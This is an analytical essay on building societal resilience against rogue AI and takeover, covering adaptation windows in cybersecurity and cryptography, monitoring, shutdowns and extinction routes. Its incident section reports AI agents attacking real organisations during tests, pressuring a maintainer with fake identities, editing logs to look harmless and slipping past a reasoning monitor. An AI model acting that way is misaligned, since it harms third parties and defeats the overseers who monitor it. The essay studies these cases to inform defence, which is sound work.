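This approach builds on two RAND papers from 2025. Geist and Moon tried to identify fundamental limits on what even a superintelligent computer could do. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater considered how to build security on such limits. In their example, Alice and Bob exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan grows more capable, Alice and Bob move their encryption keys offline,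 shield their equipment from radio signals, switch to encryption that should withstand quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

A one-time pad combines each letter of a message with a random letter from a secret key as long as the message. Suppose AIvan intercepts the letters XQJ. One key would turn them into YES, another into NOT, and so on for every three-letter message. All the keys are equally likely, so AIvan learns nothing from the intercepted letters about which message Alice sent. No amount of intelligence or computing power changes that, as long as the key stays secret and Alice never reuses it.

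Most encryption offers a weaker guarantee, because it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems and so break much of the public-key cryptography in wide use, which is why Alice and Bob change to post-quantum methods. Gruetzemacher's examples depend on the assumption that systems that are secure today would also resist a superintelligence. That assumption looks unsafe for cryptography that a quantum computer could break, and a robot's authorisation check would be only as strong as the cryptography it uses.

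Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their view as a hypothesis and don't promise perfect protection. They expect layered defences to make an attacker use more time, computing power and energy, and to make detection more likely. They also expect an AI to target people, since persuading a guard may be easier than breaking a code, so they propose requiring several people to approve a dangerous action.

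Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 50% chance of persuading each guard and must persuade all five at a site. If the guards decide independently, its chance is about 3%. If the AI can try 100 sites without penalty for failure, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the first refusal sets off an alarm and people stop the AI, its chance stays at about 3%. So requiring several guards to agree works well only if people detect failed attempts and respond in time. It also works less well if an argument that persuades one guard tends to persuade the rest.

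### Could these defences be ready, and would they be enough?

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, argues that human attackers have already beaten many of the report's safeguards. The Stuxnet malware, for example, got into computers that had no internet connection. The commentary also says the approach seems to rely on a slow takeoff, because people would have to evaluate their security repeatedly, which could take years.

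Some measures could be ready sooner than others. Manufacturers have not yet made most of the robots that a future AI might use, so they could add the authorisation hardware at the factory, while electricity companies would have to refit equipment already in service. But a rule for manufacturers would do little about robots that an AI built in factories under its own control.

Gruetzemacher considers resilience more politically tractable than slowing AI development, because people could start on it immediately. But Gruetzemacher also says that compiling a complete list of necessary safeguards would take a large and probably continuing effort by many experts, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage it. Many of the measures would also have limited effect unless countries adopted them worldwide. Building resilience in time also assumes that someone will pay for defences before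 the first disaster, which Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted in the discussion of Buterin's essay.

A complete list may be impossible anyway, just as the chimp couldn't have listed helicopters. The commentary on the RAND report warns that an AI could turn new science into weapons, as humans did with the atomic bomb, and cryptography would offer no protection against those. Even if superintelligence has limits, humans may be far below them. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* imagines an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually smart people, each running at 100 times human speed. That AI would be vastly more capable than humanity while still far from omniscient.

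Physical limits do rule out particular attacks, though. An AI can't decipher a properly used one-time pad or send a command over a cable that doesn't exist. It would have to go through people or machines instead, which might take longer and give people more chances to notice.

Gruetzemacher wants to make emergency shutdowns survivable so that leaders would dare to order them. But they would still have to believe there was an emergency, and if they trusted the AI, they wouldn't use even a perfect off-switch.

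### How close to zero is the value?

Two of the four premises don't rule out every defence. Even if takeoff is too fast for people to build new defences, they still have whatever they built beforehand. They could also use simple defences that need no advanced AI, such as a hand-operated switch, if misaligned AIs controlled the best technology. To dismiss those as well, someone would have to believe that the AI could find a way around them or that people would trust it too much to use them.

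Suppose a funder thinks that a superintelligence with a decisive lead has a 90% chance of getting around every defence people built in advance. In the other 10% of cases, the funder expects people to trust the AI and leave their defences unused 80% of the time. The defences then matter in 2% of these futures. If they prevent half of the takeovers in that 2%, they lower the risk of takeover in this band by one percentage point. For a funder who put both probabilities at 50%, the reduction would be 12.5 points.

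These figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the premises about undefended routes and trust. Even the pessimistic funder's reduction of one percentage point is more than 10,000 times the reduction that the bell-curve model gave for its strongest AI, because in that model the AI was almost certain to clear any threshold.

One percentage point is also the value of a whole programme of defences, and the next dollar might buy much less than its proportional share of that. Because an AI would look for the weakest defence, early spending may be worth little unless others complete the programme, so the usual rule of diminishing returns may not hold.

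Most resilience spending is probably worth close to zero against a superintelligence that already has a decisive strategic advantage, especially spending on defences that people would start during the takeoff or that need honest help from the leading AI. Simple physical safeguards installed beforehand could be worth somewhat more, depending mainly on whether companies and governments remain suspicious enough to use them.

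## Does a slow takeoff leave enough time to build defences?

A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, but people don't get that whole period to prepare for each new danger. The time they have to build a particular defence, such as securing software, cleaning up indoor air or stockpiling food, is the adaptation window. It runs from when people first see a dangerous capability to when it spreads to attackers or a hostile AI uses it. A defence helps against the first attack only if it is in place before the window closes.

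Suppose an AI model shows that it can break into hospital networks, and attackers get a similar model seven months later. If hospitals need two years to secure their networks, attackers have 17 months to break in. If AI gains another dangerous ability every six months, the hospitals may never catch up, even in a slow takeoff.

### Adapting to capabilities that spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basis for this approach. It describes five steps that lead to harm from AI: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most work on the risks of advanced AI addresses the first two steps, while adaptation addresses the last three and takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them.

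If a terrorist group wants to use AI to attack a power grid, governments can make the attack harder to attempt by detecting intruders better and agreeing to prosecute them across borders, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. AI tools that find and patch flaws are a defence, because they make an attack less likely to succeed. Backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid are remedies.

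Bernardi and colleagues expect that keeping a capability away from everyone who might misuse it will become less and less practical. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule that covers every developer able to build a given system would eventually have to cover small firms and perhaps individuals.

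Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. They use "resilience" for society's capacity to run this cycle, a narrower meaning than the ability to withstand, contain and recover from harm. The cycle can be very slow. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were common knowledge. They worry that AI could create problems faster than institutions can respond.

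In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this lag, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner says developers can lengthen it by delaying the spread of a capability, for example by keeping their newest models private, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting capabilities, so that preparation starts sooner.

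Toner's argument is about people who misuse AI, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI takeover. One reason for caution is that a misaligned frontier model has its abilities as soon as its developer finishes training it, before they spread more widely. Work on defences against a rogue AI therefore has to start earlier, when forecasts or weaker models first reveal the danger. A slow takeoff helps because each generation of models is only somewhat better than the last, so people can learn from the failures of weaker models, provided those models don't hide what they can do.

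### How long is the window?

The best measurements of the time available to build defences come from cybersecurity. The strongest AI models are closed, so people can use them only through the developers, who can watch for misuse and ban users. But anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. The lag between the best closed model and the best open-weight one is therefore a rough guide to how long defenders have before attackers get the same abilities.

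Lee and Barry's October 2026 study for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capability. It found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models from half a year earlier.

Three months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months before it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those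 of a closed model from February 2026.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the window for building defences seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't continue the trend, but it doesn't show a reversal because the two groups used different tests.

The half-year lag is an average, and the next lag could be quite different. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match them. Attackers might also steal a closed model instead of waiting for an open-weight one. Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make existing models much better at hacking.

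Companies also seem to expect little time to build defences. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

### Can software repairs keep up?

Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a deliberate attempt to build defences before attackers have the same AI capabilities. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic kept its model Mythos Preview from the public and gave about 50 partner organisations access so that they could find flaws in important software first.

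Finding flaws was the easy part. The partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and its model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. By late May, human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and judged 91% to be real and 62% to be both real and serious. If the 62% rate holds for the rest, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

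Fixing the flaws went much more slowly than finding them. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but they had patched only 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported to them and had not yet started on most of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By November, Anthropic's public records listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck. Only 15 of those fixes had come since September.

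The true number of fixes is uncertain. In September, Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202. Anthropic has said it probably undercounts, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier was also suspicious of the data, because the company wouldn't release details.

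By either count, maintainers would need far longer than a window of six or seven months to clear 3,900 serious flaws. Fixing 217 in seven months is 31 a month, and at that pace they would need more than ten years. At the dashboard's pace of 421 in five months, they would need almost four years.

But some organisations were much faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits better models and its engineers' better methods for steering them and filtering out false alarms. Companies that used a weaker Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

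Mozilla and these companies had paid staff who could change the code themselves, whereas Anthropic had to persuade volunteers to make changes. So a funder who wants more bugs fixed within the window should probably pay for maintainers' time before paying for more bug-finding.

A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. An attacker can study a published fix to learn what was wrong, then attack people who still have the old version. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could do this for six Firefox releases, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It cost about $1,000 each time. Attackers could exploit these particular flaws in the time between Mozilla publishing a fix and delivering it, which Mozilla can shorten by shipping its updates sooner.

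If the usual lag held, open-weight models would have caught up with Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. October brought a wave of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also thinks the heavy load on emergency responders shows that the system is working. The world's software still had many vulnerabilities when the window for building defences closed, but no catastrophe followed. Missing that window makes harm more likely, but how much more depends on who attacks and what they want.

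### The cryptography case

Cryptography is a harder test, because nobody can patch a mathematical weakness. People have to move to a different algorithm.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement doesn't name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected.

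This window opened at different times for different groups. The public had a hint in July, when researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and to improve attacks on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The US government learned of the more serious weaknesses some time before December, because the companies reported them promptly. Hospitals and banks outside these discussions learned of them in the first week of December.

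Nobody knows when the window for building defences will close. Two days before the joint statement, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability. If that lag holds, the window would close on 8 March 2027, 93 days after 5 December. The longer lag that Epoch AI found in cybersecurity would move the date to June or early July.

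These dates could be too early, because both lags start when a developer releases a closed model, and the models in question are still private. They could also be too late, because two companies independently found weaknesses within a few months. A third company or a foreign government may already have done the same, and anyone who wasn't looking now knows there are weaknesses to find.

NIST asked cryptographers for proposals for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and published its first finished standards almost eight years later, in August 2024. Organisations then have to find every place where they use the old algorithms, update their software, and replace devices that can't be updated. Both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can rely on it. They must also switch off the old method, or an attacker may be able to trick them into using it. In 2022, the US government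 set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, though they had expected to take several more years. Their critical systems should be ready sooner. This plan gives them at most seven months from the announcement, about the same as the longer estimate of the window. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Apple and Google, have backed the US government's call for everyone to move faster, but Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) gives no deadline.

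Two rich AI companies that know exactly what the danger is may only just finish the migration in time. An organisation that kept to the 2035 goal could be vulnerable for eight years. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as digital signatures, an attacker could also copy encrypted traffic now and read it later, which the migration can't prevent.

Cryptographers designed the new standards because they were worried about quantum computers, and the standards happened to be ready when AI found a different way to attack the old ones. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, unless it undermined all of the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2016, organisations would have had no finished standard to move to. Preparing for quantum computers saved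 nearly eight years of lead time against AI attacks.

### What AI labour can speed up

AI can do much of the work of defence. It already finds software flaws faster than people can handle them, and it could do more of the work of reproducing each flaw, writing a patch and testing it. In a slow takeoff, this labour gets better and cheaper as attacks do.

For software, the main remaining obstacle is deciding whether to trust AI-written patches. A misaligned AI could hide a new flaw in a patch for a program that millions of people use. In the slow-takeoff band, where there are several capable systems, maintainers could use a rival company's model to check the patch. This helps as long as the models don't miss the same flaws or cooperate against their users.

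Physical defences can take much longer to deploy than to design. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a few days. By the end of 2021, about half of the world's population had completed a first course of vaccination, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even one dose.

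Cleaner indoor air has the same problem on a larger scale. The United States has roughly 6 million commercial buildings. At 10,000 buildings a week, upgrading their ventilation would take more than 11 years. At 100,000 a week it would take just over one year, but someone would have to train the crews and make the equipment first. AI could plan the work and design cheaper filters, but it can't yet do most of the installation.

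Robots might change this later in the takeoff. Buterin argued that an AI economy able to cover fields with factories could also fit buildings with air filters, and his argument is more plausible in a slow takeoff than in the AI 2027 scenario. But the robots have to exist before the danger does. If AI learns to design pathogens years before it can run factories, human crews will have to install the filters.

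The right time to start depends on the defence. Suppose a filter programme takes three years, and the window is seven months from when someone first sees the dangerous capability. The programme has to start at least 29 months before the window opens to be ready in time. Nobody could know that early which pathogen to expect, so the defence has to work against many, as filters and stocks of protective masks do, unlike a vaccine against one virus. Software patches can be much more specific because people can write them after they know the flaw.

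AISI warns that its results can't be extended to abilities other than hacking, so the window for biology may be longer or shorter than seven months. A funder could safely wait for a warning before starting on the buildings only if the window were several times longer than that.

### Will people build defences before the harm?

Having enough time to build defences helps only if people use it. Yudkowsky objected to Buterin that people tend not to build defensive AI before the harm arrives. A company can sell a system that writes code or advertisements today, but it has a harder time finding customers for protection against an attack that hasn't happened. If defence is funded only after the first disaster, the whole adaptation window passes unused.

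Project Glasswing is evidence that at least some companies will use the time to build defences. Anthropic used its most capable model for defence before it had released the model to the public, and the partners had their own staff work on repairs. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

But cybersecurity is an unusually favourable case. Companies have suffered break-ins for decades and already employ people to prevent them. The AI that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders, so nobody had to build a separate defensive system. A filter programme or a stock of antiviral drugs has neither advantage. Even in software, widely used open-source projects that few people pay for had the longest queues.

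The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) found that efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. Funders should therefore hesitate to assume that a defence works just because it exists. For example, a hospital may have a plan for running without its computers but discover during an attack that its staff have never practised it. The lead time for a defence should include time for testing. But uneven effort also leaves gaps where additional funding could help a lot.

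Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest for defences that take years to build and protect everyone a little, which also most need an early start. This supports using philanthropic or government money to build them, though it also gives reason to doubt that the money will come.

### A slow takeoff that one project wins

So far, the defenders have had capable AI of their own, but a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee this. Kokotajlo argued in 2019, in an argument since revised, that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. Even a slow takeoff could be many times faster than the Industrial Revolution, so a short lead in time would amount to a great deal of progress.

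At ten times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 93 days, Raschka's figure, is worth about two and a half years of industrial progress, which would rarely decide a war. At a hundred times the speed, it is worth about 25 years. In March 1862, during the American Civil War, the ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden warships that were about 20 years old in a single afternoon. That gap was overwhelming against ships that couldn't adapt, but the advantage ended the next day, when the other side's own ironclad, the *Monitor*, arrived and fought the *Virginia* to a draw.

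One reply is that leads should shrink as progress speeds up, because rivals would also have better AI to help them copy the leader. If progress were ten times faster, rivals might catch up ten times faster too. A 93-day lead would then shrink to about nine days, which would allow only as much industrial progress as 93 days did before.

The record of open-weight models gives this reply little support so far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag in general ability at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December 2026 is about three months. If AI progress sped up during those 14 months, the same lag now covers more progress than it did. The measures aren't identical, though, and open-weight developers aren't the leader's closest rivals. The cryptography case suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI are close, since both found weaknesses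 at around the same time.

Christiano's point that inventors usually gain more by selling a technology than by hoarding it also counts against Kokotajlo's argument. AI companies sell access to most of their models, but they have started to withhold the most dangerous abilities, often for good reasons. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public to protect everyone's software, and both companies are keeping their cryptographic methods secret. This secrecy gives defenders more time before terrorists get the same abilities, but it would also help a leading project pull away from its rivals.

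It could also hide from everyone else that the window had opened. The world learned about the cryptographic weaknesses because two companies chose to report them. A project that sought a decisive advantage, or whose misaligned AI sought one, would have good reason to keep quiet, and governments might first learn of the capability when somebody used it. A slow takeoff would still have given them years to install filters, manual controls and better cryptography, but they would have had to do so without knowing what was coming, and with weaker AI than the project they were defending against had.

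## How capable must a rogue AI be before resilience stops helping?

Limited rogue AIs, meaning those that people could still contain, range from a single program that breaks into a company's database to millions of AIs strong enough to fight an army. Resilience is worth much more against some of these than others, mostly because of what the AI still needs from people. An AI needs computers and electricity that people control and, for now, human labor for most physical work. People can cut off each of these until the AI has a substitute.

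Gruetzemacher lists five things that an AI outside human control would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. The AI might survive in one region with only some of them. The table shows how an AI's needs change as it becomes more capable. The last row goes beyond a limited rogue AI to a superintelligence, which might take over even if it had rivals.

| What the AI can do | What it needs from people | Defences that target the need |
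|---|---|---|
| Cause damage while pursuing its task | An operator who runs it, internet access, poorly protected targets | Isolated test systems, live monitoring, careful review of outside code |
| Survive outside human control | Computers to hide on, money or stolen access | Secure data centres, fast isolation, thorough clean-up |
| Act as one of very many human-level systems | Large data centres, property, human allies, factories | Audits of data centres, limits on AI control of robots and weapons, emergency shutdowns |
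| Outthink people in almost every field, but with rivals | The same infrastructure, until machines can maintain it | Physical safeguards, aligned rival AIs, selective shutdowns |

### Damage in pursuit of a task

The weakest kind of rogue AI does damage by pursuing its assigned task too hard, without any plan to escape or gain power. Safety tests produced several examples in 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents the company found when it checked its own records after the Hugging Face breach. Testers had asked Claude models to break into fictional organisations and told them they had no internet access. But a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models attacked real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts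 had found no others as serious.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then got into a security company's database. The repository's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

The victims' defences did much less to limit the harm. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed the attacks until Anthropic contacted them. The damage stayed small largely because the models' only goal was to finish their exercise. Anthropic found no sign that the models had worked together, hidden their actions or pursued any other goal. One model stopped when it identified its target as real. But when Anthropic re-ran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually carried on attacking, so its stopping may have been luck.

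People did more to limit the harm in a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, which had internet access and lacked some of the usual safety filters. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. Another person was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and ended every run within an hour of the alert, although the behaviour had started three days earlier. The institute found no real-world harm from the runs.

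These agents behaved more like a hostile AI than Anthropic's did. One edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One also left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same exercise, and later agents used what it left. AISI concluded that the agents did this to complete their task. In some runs, an error made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. In October, AISI published a closer investigation of why Mythos 5 had attacked.

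Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. Live monitoring is cheap compared with most resilience work, though it can fail. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But one of its slower monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

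These cases don't show that the same defences would hold against stronger systems. There were only a few incidents, and the testers had asked for hacking and removed the usual safeguards. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. A more patient agent might have earned the maintainer's trust first. An agent better at deception would also have kept incidents out of the records, so nobody can know how many are missing.

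### Survival outside human control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out before Anthropic and AISI disclosed these incidents, concluded that AI systems at the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI systems would have to get much better at before they could, including long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut them down. An AI with enough of these skills could keep running after its developer tried to switch it off.

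A rogue AI would still need computers, and the number it has already reached affects how hard it is to stop. Gruetzemacher sorts hostile systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. A capable AI that has just escaped depends on a few identifiable computers, so a quick, targeted shutdown might stop it. A swarm of weaker agents spread across cloud servers and household devices is harder to remove, even though each agent is less dangerous.

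Defenders can shrink a swarm of AI copies without finding them all at once, as long as they remove copies faster than the AI makes new ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a swarm of 10,000 copies grows by 50% each week, and defenders then remove 40% of it. The swarm shrinks by 10% a week, leaving only about 40 copies after a year. If defenders remove only 30%, the swarm grows by 5% a week and reaches about 126,000 copies in a year. A modest improvement in removal helps a lot when growth and removal are nearly balanced, but much less if the swarm doubles every day.

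An AI that has been stopped from operating may have left dormant copies that start again when people restore the network. Gruetzemacher would therefore keep each restriction in place until people had verified that the threat was gone. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence of that, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do so unless the damage had been enormous.

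An AI at this level could do great harm without threatening humanity's survival. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, call this "bounded" loss of control, which people can end with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. They recommend giving each AI system only the access and authority its task requires, to limit what it can do if something goes wrong. They also argue that solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because an AI with the right goals could still malfunction. If so, these defences would keep some of their value even if alignment research succeeded completely.

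### Could human-level AIs win by numbers?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs wouldn't have to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. His argument starts from the fact that training a large AI model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. The developer of the first human-level AI can therefore run many copies on the computers used to train it.

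Karnofsky used a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate that several hundred million copies of the AI could run for about a year each, equal in number to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

That estimate assumes human-level AI arrives around 2036. Karnofsky says a later date would give a larger number, so an earlier date would presumably give a smaller one. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the copies would still outnumber the staff of Google or Intel by more than ten to one.

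The copies would have a serious weakness, though, because most of their servers might be in a few places, where people who realised what was happening could attack them or shut them down. Karnofsky thinks the AIs would therefore need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and build military equipment. They could use promises, blackmail or deception to get people to rent the property for them. Or they could stay on a company's servers and make it look as if they were still working for the company.

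Defenders can look for each of these things. Data centre operators could check who is renting large amounts of computing and what for. A company could have a rival's AI audit its servers, since its own AIs might be part of the deception. Police and banks already investigate blackmail and unexplained money. These checks would work best before the AIs had somewhere safe to go.

People might also give the AIs much of what they need without being deceived. Karnofsky expects businesses to use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, and perhaps to let them operate robots and weapons. RAND warns that a software update could turn millions of robots into physical bodies for hostile AIs, but adds that existing security practices could reduce the risk if people applied them properly.

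Karnofsky doesn't think spreading AI among many companies and governments would solve the problem. If the AIs cooperated against people, the balance of power that mattered would be between all the AIs and all the humans. Deploying very few AIs might not be safe either, because an escaped AI would then have little competition for servers to copy itself onto. Resilience against human-level AIs therefore depends heavily on whether they cooperate, a question Davidson and Finnveden disputed in the discussion of AI 2027.

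### What would extinction require?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more reassuring. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and examined three ways it might do so.

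- **Nuclear war.** The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Engineered diseases.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Several diseases together might kill nearly everyone they reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers couldn't rule this route out.
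- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise the production of these gases without anyone stopping it.

The last route came closest to disproving the hypothesis. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report calls this route a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

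On any of these routes, the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer writes that an attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these four, but that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. Alignment research addresses the AI's aim, and resilience can address the other three requirements, for example through manual controls at chemical plants, international monitoring of dangerous gases and better surveillance for new diseases.

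AI's dependence on human maintainers currently offers the most protection. If a pandemic killed the people who run power stations and data centres, the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down, according to the report quoted in The Sociable. The AI then couldn't hunt down the survivors.

RAND's findings conflict with Karnofsky's less than they seem to, because Karnofsky asks whether AIs could defeat humanity and RAND asks whether an AI could kill every person. Conquest usually requires far fewer deaths. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered within a day of the German bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about a thousand people in a country of almost nine million. An AI that needed human maintainers could conquer people and keep them working while it built robots to replace them. It would then have no deadline for deciding what to do with the survivors.

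RAND also considered only known routes, and a much more capable AI might find others. So the study is better evidence about weaker AIs than about superintelligence. It gives good reason to think that extinction is much harder to cause than a catastrophe that kills billions, and that isolated communities with their own food could make it even harder. That should matter a lot to a funder who cares mainly about preventing extinction, but less to one who cares about preventing a takeover, since the isolated communities might survive and still never regain control.

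### Making a shutdown survivable

AIs that have spread through the world's data centres would still need electricity, so people might stop them by cutting the power. But that would also stop water pumps, refrigerators and hospital equipment. Gruetzemacher expects an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure to disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, and would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control. Shutting down networks for several days would do less harm, but supply chains depend on those networks, so it could still cause severe shortages.

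Backup food, medicine and power therefore also make a shutdown easier to survive, so leaders are more likely to order one when they need to. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) had already noted that people might deliberately cause a global loss of electricity to stop a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher develops the idea and treats the ability to survive a shutdown as a separate form of resilience.

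Suppose a shutdown would kill 400 million people and has a 50% chance of stopping an AI that would otherwise kall all 8 billion. Leaders who want to minimise expected deaths should order it only if they are at least about 10% sure that the threat is real. If backup supplies would cut the deaths from a shutdown to 40 million, they would need to be only about 1% sure. They could then act on weaker evidence, and so probably earlier, before the AI has spread further. They would also order more unnecessary shutdowns, and the deaths from those would offset some of the lives saved.

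Real leaders might wait for much stronger evidence, since the public would blame them for deaths from the blackout if the threat turned out to be false. Suppose better preparation raises the chance that they act in a real emergency from 20% to 50%, and a blackout prevents a takeover half of the time. Preparation then lowers the chance of a takeover in such an emergency by 15 percentage points, without making any computer harder to hack. This benefit belongs in the AI total because the blackout would be a response to a rogue AI.

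The world isn't ready for a long shutdown. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that it has only a few months of stored food, and they consider storing several years' worth too expensive. Without industry, farms would produce about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare, or about 2 billion tonnes a year on the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland. Eight billion people need about 1.6 billion tonnes a year, so there would be just enough food, but much of it would be far from the people who need it. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest growing more food near cities, fitting ships with sails, using animals to pull vehicles, and coordinating by shortwave radio. Many of their proposals still need testing, and Gruetzemacher writes that no country has acted on this kind of research.

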